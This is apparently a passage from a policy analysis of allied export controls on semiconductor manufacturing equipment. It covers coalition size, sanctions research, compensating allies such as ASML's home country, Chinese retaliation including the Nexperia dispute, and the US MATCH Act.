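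The group could instead leave enforcement to national authorities and inspect their work. The 1998 OECD convention against bribery works this way. Members pass their own laws and use their own courts, while a central inspection system checks that they are policing their firms. For export controls, inspectors would check whether a government visits buyers, investigates suspicious orders and brings prosecutions. With 42 members, a central body would carry out 42 reviews in each round, compared with 1,722 if every member had to inspect every other.

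A group can also set conditions for entry. Koremenos and colleagues argue that a demanding requirement reveals which applicants intend to cooperate, since a country that plans to break the rules has less reason to meet it. The World Trade Organization, for example, makes applicants change their domestic economic rules before they join. An export control group could require a working licensing office and a record of inspections. But the transit countries that most need better enforcement would find these conditions hardest to meet.

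### Sensitive information

Members of a control group share several kinds of secrets. Intelligence about a front company may reveal how an agency found it. Licence applications contain firms' prices, customers and technical details. If drafts of new controls leak, the target learns what to buy before the rules change.

The table's 1% chance of a leak is arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure. The risk of at least one leak rises by roughly one percentage point with each of the first few members, then a little more slowly. As with vetoes, some members add more risk than others. A government that deliberately shares information with the target is far more dangerous than forty careful ones, and Russia has reportedly used information from Wassenaar for intelligence gathering.

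A group can protect its intelligence sources by telling some members less, but this weakens enforcement. If customs officers in a transit country know only that a shipment is suspicious, they may not know which buyer to question or what the false papers look like. Wolf, who ran the export control side of the US Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, suggests in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023) that licensing officials share declassified versions of classified information. Declassifying takes time and removes details, but it would allow a fairly wide group to act on the same warnings without revealing the sources to every member.

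### Is the fourth supplier worth admitting?

To compare these costs with the gains from membership, suppose that each member costs the group the equivalent of 10 denied machines a year.

| Members | Net denial | Cost of the group | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A, B | 68 | 20 | 48 |
| A, B, C | 92 | 30 | 62 |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | 40 | 60 |

D adds 8 and costs 10, so it should stay outside. The group does best with three members and some remaining leakage.

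This conclusion depends on the assumptions. After five years, when outsiders have had time to expand, D would add 15 and be worth admitting. If each pair of members cost 4 machines, B would cost 4, C 8 and D 12. A late member would then have to contribute more than an early one to be worth admitting, even though it usually contributes less.

If 10% of withheld machines leak through the transit country T, adding T to a group of A, B and C would gain 9.5, slightly less than the cost of a full member. But T would help by inspecting cargo and licensing traders, which doesn't require a vote on the control list. Cooperating with T without giving it a vote would be well worthwhile if it cost only 3.

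### Starting small or starting broad

Those who favour starting small often cite a 1998 model by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. Gilligan explains it with eleven states arranged in a line, from the one that wants the strictest common policy to the one that wants the loosest. If all eleven join and decide by majority, they adopt the policy preferred by the sixth state, which is in the middle. If only the five strictest join, they adopt the third state's policy. The founders can then admit others as those states come to accept stricter rules. (Downs and colleagues assumed a two-thirds majority, which leads to the same conclusion.)

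Gilligan objects that the result depends on making every member adopt the same policy. In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate commitment for each. The invited states can accept or refuse, and if any refuses, another proposal follows. Under these rules, a reluctant state can join with a modest commitment without weakening anyone else's, so the group only loses that state's contribution by excluding it.

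Some large agreements fit this description. The Montreal Protocol set different limits for different countries. It took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89% of the world's market economies. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler 1992) describes an "impulse to universality" in American policy after 1945, with fairly low barriers to joining.

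In Gilligan's model, harm is something like pollution, where one country's reduction still helps if its neighbour reduces less. Export controls on interchangeable goods are different, because a member with mild restrictions can supply what a stricter one withholds. For such goods, suppliers need closely matched rules, and the concern of Downs and colleagues is justified.

Separate commitments make more sense when members do different things. The Netherlands can restrict lithography machines, the United States can restrict the machines its own firms make, and Malaysia can check re-exports, without any of them adopting all of the others' rules. A group that divides the work this way can be broad, but countries that supply the same machine still have to agree on how to restrict it.

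A group that starts out effective may become less so as it admits more members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises this possibility for the world trade system, where governments have to reach consensus. The same concern applies to any export control group that gives each new member a veto over future changes.

Koremenos and colleagues argue that governments worried about cheating should restrict membership, while those worried about an unfair division of gains should widen it, because more members allow more trades. Since changing the membership can't solve both problems at once, they suggest negotiating over more subjects instead, so that a government that loses on one can gain on another. But broader negotiations take longer, and a dispute over one subject can hold up the rest.

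### What studies of sanctions have found

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether sanctions work better when more countries take part. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) assumes that a government acting without others' help will probably fail. It also shows that the leading government has to use money and diplomatic effort to get that help.

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found no statistical support for the assumption that cooperation among governments makes sanctions more successful. Earlier tests had found either no relationship between cooperation and success or a negative one, and at least four studies had concluded that successful sanctions involved the least cooperation. Most of this work used cases compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Drezner checked their ratings of cooperation against trade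 figures for 1950–1990.

| Cooperation | Cases | Leading country's share of the target's trade | Share of all sanctioning countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Minor | 24 | 18.3% | 20.3% |
| Modest | 15 | 14.4% | 38.2% |
| Significant | 10 | 21.1% | 56.2% |

The ratings held up, since more cooperation did go with more of the target's trade, but it did not produce more concessions. Drezner's tests pointed to enforcement as the reason. Governments that joined informal coalitions tended to back out over time, which gave the target a reason to wait. The tests gave less support to two other explanations: that governments seek help mainly in their most serious disputes, where the target is least willing to give way, and that a coalition can't easily compromise once it has agreed on its demands.

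But cooperation helped the leading country when international organisations supported it. Without that support, the outcome was significantly worse than if the country had acted alone. Drezner concludes that "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one". In this account, organisations hold coalitions together more by reassuring members, helping governments resist pressure at home and providing benefits that make it worthwhile to stay than by punishing members that leave. Similarly, according to Koremenos and colleagues, Martin showed that governments keep up sanctions partly because they don't want to damage an organisation that is useful to them in other ways.

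Miers and Morgan (2002), in *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success*, offered a different explanation. They used spatial models, which represent each government's preferred outcome as a point, with one dimension for each issue in dispute. The sanctioning governments may all want the target to move in the same direction on a single issue, but when there are several issues they may want different things, and the target might split the coalition by satisfying only some of its members.

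*Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) tested three explanations on a newer, separate collection of cases, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data. In these cases, multilateral sanctions appeared to work more often than unilateral ones, which contradicts the older finding on cooperation in general. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the advantage depended on how many issues were at stake and whether an international institution was involved. This supports the spatial models and agrees with Drezner about institutions.

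The disagreement matters less for chip controls than it might seem, because all these studies measure whether the target changed its behaviour, and a chip control can succeed without a concession from China if it keeps the machines out. By that standard, the old data also support cooperation, since the sanctioning countries' share of the target's trade rises from 18% to 56%. The studies matter more to a government that hopes to trade the controls for a Chinese concession.

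Drezner's warning about informal coalitions applies in either case, and the understanding between the American, Dutch and Japanese governments is extremely informal. So far it has not broken up as Drezner would predict. The Dutch and Japanese governments have added controls since 2023, and the most visible loosening was the American government's agreement to consider sales of H200 chips to China. But three and a half years is a short test, and American pressure may have partly taken the place of an organisation.

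### The officials who do the work

Any arrangement centred on the United States depends on BIS, whose officials know both the technology and the law. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026) reports "massive staff departures" from the bureau, including experts who had negotiated earlier agreements with allies. In such an arrangement, these departures and the bureau's reduced contact with foreign governments affect every member at once, because the other governments have relied on BIS to connect them. CSIS doubts that the bureau could now conduct the specialised talks needed for another agreement on chipmaking equipment.

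A shortage of officials was already a concern before these departures. In 2023 Wolf listed people's objections to a new control regime, including that American and allied staff were fully occupied with existing work and the measures against Russia. Wolf thought such objections were valid but could be overcome. Wolf also considered the allies far behind the United States in their legal powers and their capacity to analyse policy and investigate violations. Most allies had to act against Russia under sanctions laws because their export control laws did not allow them to act outside the multilateral regimes. A new member may therefore need help from the leader's staff before it can contribute much.

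The EU could count as one member or as 27. Its 27 states each license exports and enforce the rules themselves, and the Commission has no enforcement office comparable to BIS. In a group with the United States and Japan, the EU might have one seat, but if all its member states had to approve each decision, any of 29 governments could block it. If each government agreed with probability 0.95, as assumed above, the chance that all 29 would agree would be 0.23. If the Netherlands joined instead of the whole EU, the chance of agreement would be 0.86, but goods could still leave through other EU countries.

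The think tank CEPA reported in 2023 that the EU took nearly six years to negotiate the 2021 regulation that governs its control list, and that member governments accepted less central authority than the Commission proposed. A committee of the European Parliament has suggested creating a European export control agency, which could give exporters more consistent decisions and foreign governments a single office to deal with. But member states regard export controls as part of their national security and have been reluctant to give up control of them.

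### What firms pay, and what common rules save

When governments use different lists, a company with plants in four countries may have to classify the same machine four times and explain to customers why one plant can ship it and another can't. Ownership rules add to the work. In September 2025 BIS published a rule, since delayed, that extended restrictions on listed companies to any firm they own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly. Exporters would have to trace each buyer's chain of ownership. Transatlantic technology associations have complained that the burden of American rules discourages European companies from working with American partners and gives them a reason to avoid American technology.

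Supporters of larger groups reply that common rules reduce this burden. With one list, a firm classifies each product once. Officials also save work because they can copy an entry that engineers from several countries have already tested instead of drafting their own.

A larger group can also save more licensing work. If members trust each other enough to drop licences for trade within the group, each newcomer removes the need for applications in both directions with every existing member. Three countries have six possible directions of trade among them, 17 have 272, and 42 have 1,722. Wolf proposes such relief for countries that meet common standards on legal powers, staffing and enforcement. Licensing officers would then have more time for exports to riskier destinations.

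A few large suppliers account for most trade in chipmaking equipment, so later members would save much less paperwork than this count implies. The group also has to be sure that a newcomer will stop its traders from reselling goods that membership lets them buy without a licence. If a country has many resellers and few inspectors, the losses from diversion could easily outweigh the savings on paperwork.

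## Unequal losses, compensation and Chinese retaliation

A group that would gain from another member still has to persuade that country to join. Export controls are meant to make every member safer, but only a few firms in a few countries lose sales, and China can choose which of them to punish.

### When a government will join

A government has reason to join a control, and to keep enforcing it, if

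security gained + compensation > lost sales + expected retaliation + gain from letting others bear the cost

The last term has two parts. A country outside the group still benefits from the members' controls, and its firms can take the orders that members' firms refuse. Both parts grow as more countries join.

Suppose firms in D, the smallest supplier in the four-supplier example, normally earn $10 million on each machine, and that scarcity adds $0.25 million for every machine the target is short. D normally sells 5 machines a year and can sell 8 once others stop selling.

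| Members | Machines the target is short | D's profit per machine | D's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $10 million | $50 million |
| A | 20 | $15 million | $120 million |
| A, B | 68 | $27 million | $216 million |
| A, B, C | 92 | $33 million | $264 million |

D's entry denies the target 8 machines a year, whether D joins early or late. If D's government values each denied machine at $20 million, joining is worth $160 million a year to it. It would join right after A, when joining costs it $120 million a year, but not as the last member, when joining costs it $264 million. To join last, it would want at least $104 million a year in compensation, or $154 million if it also faced a 10% chance of losing $500 million to retaliation.

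If D joins early, it faces the same temptation later, because once B and C have joined, it could earn $264 million by leaving. Compensation that persuades a country to join may therefore be too little to keep it enforcing the rules.

Real governments don't count a firm's profits as their own, and a holdout that sold openly at such prices would come under pressure. But the price rise is realistic, since Chinese sellers charged Russia far more than their other customers as coalition suppliers withdrew.

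### What firms stand to lose

China provided 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, and ASML expects it to provide about 20% in 2026. ASML expects total revenue of at least €44 billion (about $49 billion) in 2026, according to 蕃新聞's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026). Revenue from China would then be about €8.8 billion, compared with about €10.2 billion in 2024. The amount would fall much less than the share because chipmakers elsewhere are buying so many EUV machines for AI. China's share varies widely by quarter. It was 42% in the third quarter of 2025, as Taipei Times (2025) reported, then 14% of equipment sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 23% in the third.

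ASML forecasts a gross margin of about 56%. If its Chinese sales earn the same margin, the $9 billion of sales that the MATCH Act could put at risk generate about $5 billion a year in profit before research and overheads.

Tokyo Electron made 44% of its revenue in China in its 2024 financial year, and the House committee's figures imply about 40% for the three large American toolmakers together. In the companies' annual reports for 2025, China's share of revenue had fallen to around a third for the American companies but was still about 40% for Tokyo Electron.

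Samsung and SK hynix are exposed mainly through their plants in China. By common industry estimates, these plants make a third or more of Samsung's flash memory and a similar share of SK hynix's DRAM, the working memory of computers. The companies can't move the plants, so South Korea's government has to consider both how China might treat them and whether the United States will let the companies buy new machines for them.

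Firms could make up for some of these lost sales by selling elsewhere. Just Security notes that Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese chipmakers now compete with Chinese ones for ASML's DUV machines. In September 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, urged South Korean firms to supply high-bandwidth memory to the United States and its allies rather than to China, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. Firms lose little money by following that advice while memory is scarce. Older chipmaking machines are harder to redirect, because much of the demand for them comes from new plants in China.

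ASML also worries about its future market. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that Chinese customers have little reason to replace ASML's machines as long as they can buy them. ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument. Fouquet also said that China has a very long way to go before it catches up, which suggests that the loss of sales to Chinese competitors would come late.

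### Offsetting the losses

Park argues that Washington must acknowledge and offset these uneven losses if it wants its allies to keep cooperating. When Japan agreed to restrict equipment exports in 2023, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried that the restrictions would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that rely on Chinese customers. China Focus' *The Alliance Tax* complains that Washington measures success by how many partners join each round of restrictions and gives too little weight to what they lose by joining.

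Matching rules are a partial remedy. Miller observed in *U.S. allies are on board for China chip tech controls after all* (2023) that sharing the costs had reduced companies' complaints about lost exports. But matching rules don't help ASML, which has no foreign competitor in advanced lithography.

Park's conclusion follows from the participation condition, but compensation is hard to set because each government has reason to exaggerate its losses. If late members are paid more than early ones, governments also have reason to delay joining.

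#### Exemptions for plants in China

The first compensation was a one-year exemption, granted in October 2022, for South Korean and Taiwanese companies' plants in China. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, this avoided a major shock to the South Korean economy. It adds that American and South Korean officials then began working together on export controls and on a long-term exit from the plants in China.

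In October 2023 Washington extended the exemptions indefinitely. *Control shift*, an article on the American-led control system, reports that the South Korean and Taiwanese governments secured and announced the extensions, with TSMC's coming four days after the South Korean firms'. Each government could show its industry that it had gained something by cooperating with Washington.

The open-ended exemptions lasted about two years. In August and September 2025 BIS withdrew them with effect from 31 December. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not expansion or better technology. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC then received annual approvals for 2026. BIS had a reason to withdraw the exemptions, because they let advanced machines into China, where nobody can guarantee who will control them in a crisis. But a permission that Washington can refuse to renew each year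 is worth much less than an open-ended one to a company planning a plant that will run for decades. Other governments may also put less trust in the next exemption they are offered.

#### Access to AI chips and other favours

Access to AI chips can more easily persuade countries that host data centres than countries that supply chipmaking equipment. Advanced chips now need an American licence to go to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, so Washington can offer those governments faster approvals in return for checks on resellers and data-centre tenants. However, Morrison Foerster describes an exclusion for American-owned buyers, which lets American cloud companies build in these countries whatever the local government does. This weakens both the reward for cooperating and the penalty for refusing. Japan and the Netherlands, which supply equipment, already have access to the chips,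 and more chips would not make up for Tokyo Electron's or ASML's lost sales.

CNAS (2026) proposed that the United States offer South Korea certainty on tariffs, faster investment screening and export licensing for priority projects, and reliable visas for Korean firms' employees. These proposals are meant to integrate the two countries' supply chains in several industries, but they would also suit a bargain over export controls. Washington would give up little, partly because the proposals remove obstacles that Washington itself created.

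#### The Taiwan agreement

Under its trade agreement with the United States, Taiwan gets better trade terms and access to the American market. In exchange, Just Security reports, Article 5.2 obliges Taiwan to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export control regulations. Taiwanese officials would then enforce restrictions that Washington has so far applied from abroad.

Because of this link, a tariff dispute could put the export controls at risk. Part of Taiwan's reward is relief from tariffs the United States imposed in 2025, so a Taiwanese exporter might reasonably see that relief as the end of a penalty.

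Taiwan also depends on American military support more than the Netherlands does. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the Journal of Chinese Political Science, uses James Morrow's 1991 theory of unequal alliances to explain how a dominant ally can use rewards and punishments to get others to comply, but can trap them in policies that harm them if it is too dominant. Taiwan's agreement to the clause is therefore weak evidence that better trade terms alone would persuade a more independent country to agree.

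### Nexperia

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a Chinese technology group. It makes simple, cheap chips for products such as car lights and airbags, and more than 70% of its chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging. Tan (2026) describes in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* how the company became the centre of a dispute between three governments.

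In December 2024 BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List. This did not affect its subsidiary Nexperia until September 2025, when BIS's 50% ownership rule extended the restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. Dutch officials knew the rule was coming, but Tan writes that their American counterparts presented it more as a "ransom note" demanding the removal of Nexperia's chief executive than as an attempt to coordinate.

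At the end of September the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator. The government denied responding to American pressure, but according to court documents, Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed Zhang.

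China then barred Nexperia and its subcontractors from exporting components from China, and told the company's Chinese employees to ignore orders from the Netherlands. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might have to close.

China was also tightening its controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and precision machinery. ASML prepared for disruption. The Edge Singapore quoted Dassen as saying the company had the materials it needed for "the next couple of months", but that the effect on the wider industry was hard to predict.

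Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce at the end of October. The United States reduced tariffs and, from November 2025, suspended the rule on subsidiaries. China paused its rare-earth controls and promised to curb exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl. China also eased the restrictions on Nexperia on 1 November, and later that month the Dutch government suspended its order as a gesture of goodwill. European carmakers did not find a way round the shortage until January 2026.

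Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese sides were still in dispute a year later. In November 2026, the Dutch side sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia entities for $2 billion. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Dutch side accuses them of breaking internal agreements and building a separate supply chain in China, which Wingtech denies. A Dutch court also granted Nexperia an injunction to protect its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

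On 11 November the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw certain claims before a Chinese court, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reported. Penalties for disobeying can reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials the court put in charge are now looking for investors. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed doing so, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

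The American rule is still suspended. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. China also extended by two months its suspension of an April 2025 ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

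The Nexperia case shows how little control an ally may have over its losses. Washington wrote the rule that exposed Nexperia and later traded it away, while the Dutch government was left with a divided company. Some of the damage also fell on Swedish and German carmakers, whose governments had no part in the decision. A Dutch minister weighing another chip control would have to consider at least the carmakers' complaints, and possibly their losses. The case is an imperfect example of retaliation against a country that joined an export control, because the Dutch government had taken over a Chinese-owned company and had not adopted the American rule.

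### Does a larger group spread retaliation?

Suppose China is prepared to inflict at most $12 billion of damage a year in total, because retaliation also hurts its own exporters. Enlarging the group from three members to six would then cut the average loss from $4 billion each to $2 billion. But if China can inflict $4 billion on each member separately, doubling the group doubles the total damage and leaves each member's loss unchanged. Even with the $12 billion limit, China could concentrate all the damage on one country as a warning to the rest. The average loss would be the same, but that would not reassure a government that expected to be the target.

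China has tended to retaliate against particular countries and companies. SIPRI reports that it used export controls against Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. China also restricted exports to some European companies, officially because of their arms sales to Taiwan, though it did so a day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese firms accused of supplying Russia's arms industry. Its mineral controls have given it a much more detailed picture of which foreign companies depend on its products. It can use that information to hurt one company or country with little harm to itself, so new members may well become additional targets.

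Tan proposes that allies promise to retaliate together. The United States and the EU each take 15–16% of China's exports, so together they have far more leverage than either has alone. Tan suggests that in the Nexperia case, they and other allies could have warned China that if it stopped chip shipments, they would all restrict goods such as machine tools, chemical precursors and aircraft components.

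Such a threat might deter China, but if the members carried it out, they would lose more exports, and firms with no stake in the original dispute would lose sales. Tan accepts that it would fail unless every member took part. If six governments were each 95% reliable, as in the earlier table, all six would keep the promise only 74% of the time. SIPRI warns that answering China's controls with similar ones could escalate the conflict and harm everyone.

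Preparing for retaliation is less risky than punishing it. Governments could hold shared stocks of minerals and common chips, or invest together in packaging plants outside China. Tan points out that the first country to move its supply chain pays the most while others wait. Moving together removes part of that reason to delay. The American-led Pax Silica partnership on chip supply chains could be extended to older chips. These measures reduce the expected cost of retaliation for every member, and a larger group can spread the expense more widely. But they would take years to replace Nexperia's Chinese operations, and carmakers ran short of chips within weeks.

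How members write their rules may also affect the risk of retaliation. In April 2026 China adopted regulations that let it forbid companies operating there from complying with foreign laws it considers improperly extraterritorial. ASML could then face an American order to stop a sale and a Chinese order not to obey it. Just Security argues that if allies restricted the same sales under their own laws, China would lose its basis for invoking these regulations. That may be true of these regulations, but China's treatment of Japan suggests that China can retaliate without a dispute about extraterritorial law. The Dutch government still fears that following American policy more closely would complicate its relations with China.

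### The leader's own sales to China

Allies also look at what the United States itself gives up. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier American limits, but it reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology. He also linked the sales to the agreement under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the much more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the American government. He said this would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers while protecting national security.

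The administration's policy may be consistent. If China can buy good American chips but not the machines to make its own, Nvidia keeps its market and Huawei struggles to expand. But this works only if the allies keep refusing to sell China the machines while an American firm sells it the finished chips. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers share in the revenue from Nvidia's chips, but toolmakers gain at most indirectly, when Nvidia's suppliers buy more machines.

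Making an H200 requires ASML's EUV machines, which the Netherlands agreed to keep out of China at a high economic cost. Tan argues that if Washington then lets China buy the chips made with them, allies will conclude that burden-sharing is "a one-way street". In terms of the participation condition, chip sales reduce the security gained from equipment controls, because China has less need to make chips it can buy, but they don't reduce ASML's losses.

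An ally that adopts a control because of a military threat may also see Washington withdraw its own version in return for an unrelated concession. The administration made such trades with design software in the summer of 2025 and with the rule on subsidiaries that autumn. These bargains secured supplies of rare earths, which probably helped allied manufacturers as well as American ones. But SIPRI argues that such bargaining erodes the trust that cooperation requires and weakens export controls as a security tool. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that because American and Chinese companies dominate AI infrastructure, controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to keep them. Park reports that even disagreement within the administration about the H20 created doubt about its commitment.

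Most of the evidence on how allies have reacted comes from analysts. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan is known to have withdrawn its equipment controls because of the H20 or H200 sales, and Japan added another item to its controls in 2026. The effect of these sales may be easier to see in the next negotiation, because a government that expects Washington to relax its own controls within a year or two has reason to ask for compensation in advance or to adopt only rules it can quickly reverse.

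## Extending one country's law to its allies

The United States can apply American law to an ally's exports without compensating the ally or waiting for it to act. A Dutch or Japanese firm would then need permission from American officials for exports from its home country. Two American rules make this possible, and the MATCH Act would use both against countries whose own controls on chipmaking equipment fall short.

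### When American law covers a Dutch machine

Under the minimum-content (*de minimis*) rule, whether American controls cover a foreign product depends on how much of its price comes from American parts that would need a licence if shipped on their own. Suppose a Dutch firm sells a machine to a Chinese plant for $60 million. The machine contains $18 million of American parts, but only $9 million of them would need an American licence to go to China. That is 15% of the price, below the usual 25% threshold, so the rule doesn't cover the machine.

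If BIS then adds another $7 million of these parts to its control list, the share rises to 27% and the Dutch firm needs an American licence. The firm can avoid the licence requirement again by buying $2 million of the parts from Japan, which lowers the share to 23%.

BIS can also set the threshold at zero for a particular machine. It did this in October 2023 for sales of ASML's NXT:1980i to certain advanced plants. ASML then needed an American licence for these sales, although Dutch law did not control the machine until September 2024.

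The foreign direct product rule applies to a product based on how it was made. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) describes it as covering any product in the world that American technology, software or equipment helped to produce. In practice, BIS limits each version of the rule to certain products and certain destinations or customers. For the Dutch machine, BIS would check whether it is a listed type, whether it is going to China, and whether American technology was used to make the machine or any chip inside it.

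The last condition is very easy to meet. A $20 controller chip in the machine is enough, if a Taiwanese factory made it with American etching tools. Replacing American parts with Japanese ones no longer helps, because the Japanese parts contain chips made the same way.

### Exemption as a reward

When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries that it thought had matching controls or expected to adopt them. So the machine in the example needs only a Dutch licence if it ships from the Netherlands, but the same machine made by a South Korean firm and shipped from South Korea would need an American licence.

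Exporters deal only with their own country's licensing office, and their government decides which sales to allow. The 2022 exemptions for countries that matched the controls on Russia worked the same way.

On chipmaking equipment, however, Washington granted the exemption before Dutch and Japanese controls were complete. Those controls still left out most servicing and many parts, so exempt firms could do business in China that American firms could not. Washington could no longer offer the exemption in return for closing those gaps and could only threaten to withdraw it.

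### A threat from 1951

The Battle Act of 1951 relied instead on other countries' dependence on American aid. A country that knowingly let embargoed goods go to the Soviet bloc would lose its military, economic and financial aid. The cut-off was mandatory for arms, but for other strategic goods the president could continue the aid if ending it would harm American security.

No president ever cut off aid under the Act. Denmark delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union in 1952 and kept its aid. Punishing a NATO member would have weakened the alliance that the embargo was meant to protect. CoCom's members shortened their list considerably in 1954, largely at Britain's urging, and in 1957 Britain dropped the stricter embargo on China over American objections. By then Western Europe needed much less American aid, so the threat of losing it was much weaker. The threat may still have prevented some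 sales, since Washington would have had no case to decide if a government gave in and cancelled the sale.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April, with co-sponsors from both parties. He then offered a milder version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), for a committee meeting on 22 April. Published accounts give the deadline for allies as 150 or 240 days, and each figure is correct for a different version.

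| | As introduced, 2 April | Substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| List of machines and plants due | 60 days after enactment | 90 days |
| Deadline for allied controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Exports of covered machines to China | Refused | Presumed refused |
| Servicing of covered machines in China | Refused | Needs a licence |
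| Named Chinese chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, if already restricted on 1 January 2026 |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 5 years |

Both versions also cover Chinese toolmakers and any plant in China that makes advanced chips. They leave out existing plants whose owners are based outside China and the other "countries of concern", so the Act would not stop Samsung and SK hynix from equipping their existing plants in China.

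American officials would first list the types of machine that no country of concern makes in large numbers with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The April bill also names some types outright, including all immersion DUV machines and equipment for etching at very low temperatures. The substitute relies mainly on existing entries in the American control list, but removes a performance condition from one so that it covers more lithography machines.

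The definition of a covered plant changed more. The April bill includes plants owned by any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of the named firms. Read literally, that could cover a European chipmaker's plant in Europe because the chipmaker was working with Hua Hong. The substitute drops this clause.

The Commerce and State Departments would have to start negotiating with "allied supplier countries" as soon as the Act became law. The term covers any country that makes covered machines or components and is not a country of concern, whether or not it is an ally. That would include the Netherlands and Japan, and probably Germany and South Korea.

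To pass the test, an ally must control both the machines and sales of almost anything else to the covered plants. It can copy the American controls or adopt others "having the same practical effect". This wording suits the Netherlands and Japan, which can't easily write a rule that applies only to China. But the practical effect of a control depends on which licences officials grant, and Japan doesn't publish how much trade it stops. American officials would need to see confidential licensing decisions to apply the test fairly.

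At the deadline, the departments must either certify that every supplier country has passed or send Congress a list of those that have not. American controls then automatically extend to covered machines from any listed country. The Commerce Department could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, using a minimum-content threshold of zero, or restrict what foreign firms may do with essential American components. The substitute would also let Commerce withdraw the existing exemptions or use a rule that already forbids anyone to service goods they know were exported illegally. Commerce would write to the toolmakers' chief executives to explain their obligations and the penalties.

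This design avoids part of the problem with unanimity, because one government that refuses cannot hold up the controls on everyone else. The clause on servicing is cruder, because it takes effect if any supplier country fails and is not limited to the countries on the list. If Japan passed and the Netherlands did not, Japanese engineers would apparently need American licences too, at least until Washington granted Japan relief.

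Washington may lift its controls on an ally that later passes the test, but does not have to, so a Dutch minister who asked parliament for a new law could not promise that the American controls would end. If Washington does lift them and the ally then weakens its rules, Washington must restore them within 60 days of finding out.

The substitute also protects American toolmakers. Under it, nothing in the Act directs officials to adopt controls stricter in practice than the allies' own, and officials may not extend the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. These clauses suggest that equal treatment of American and allied firms is a goal in itself, alongside keeping machines out of China.

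### The defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the MATCH Act in the spring, and a Senate version puts more weight on positive incentives but is the same in substance (ChinaTalk, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

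On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the MATCH Act might be delayed until the following year. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, wrote that the House could vote that week. They quote McGuire as saying that Congress had softened the Act but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. Their report gives no deadline for allies in this version, so neither April figure necessarily applies.

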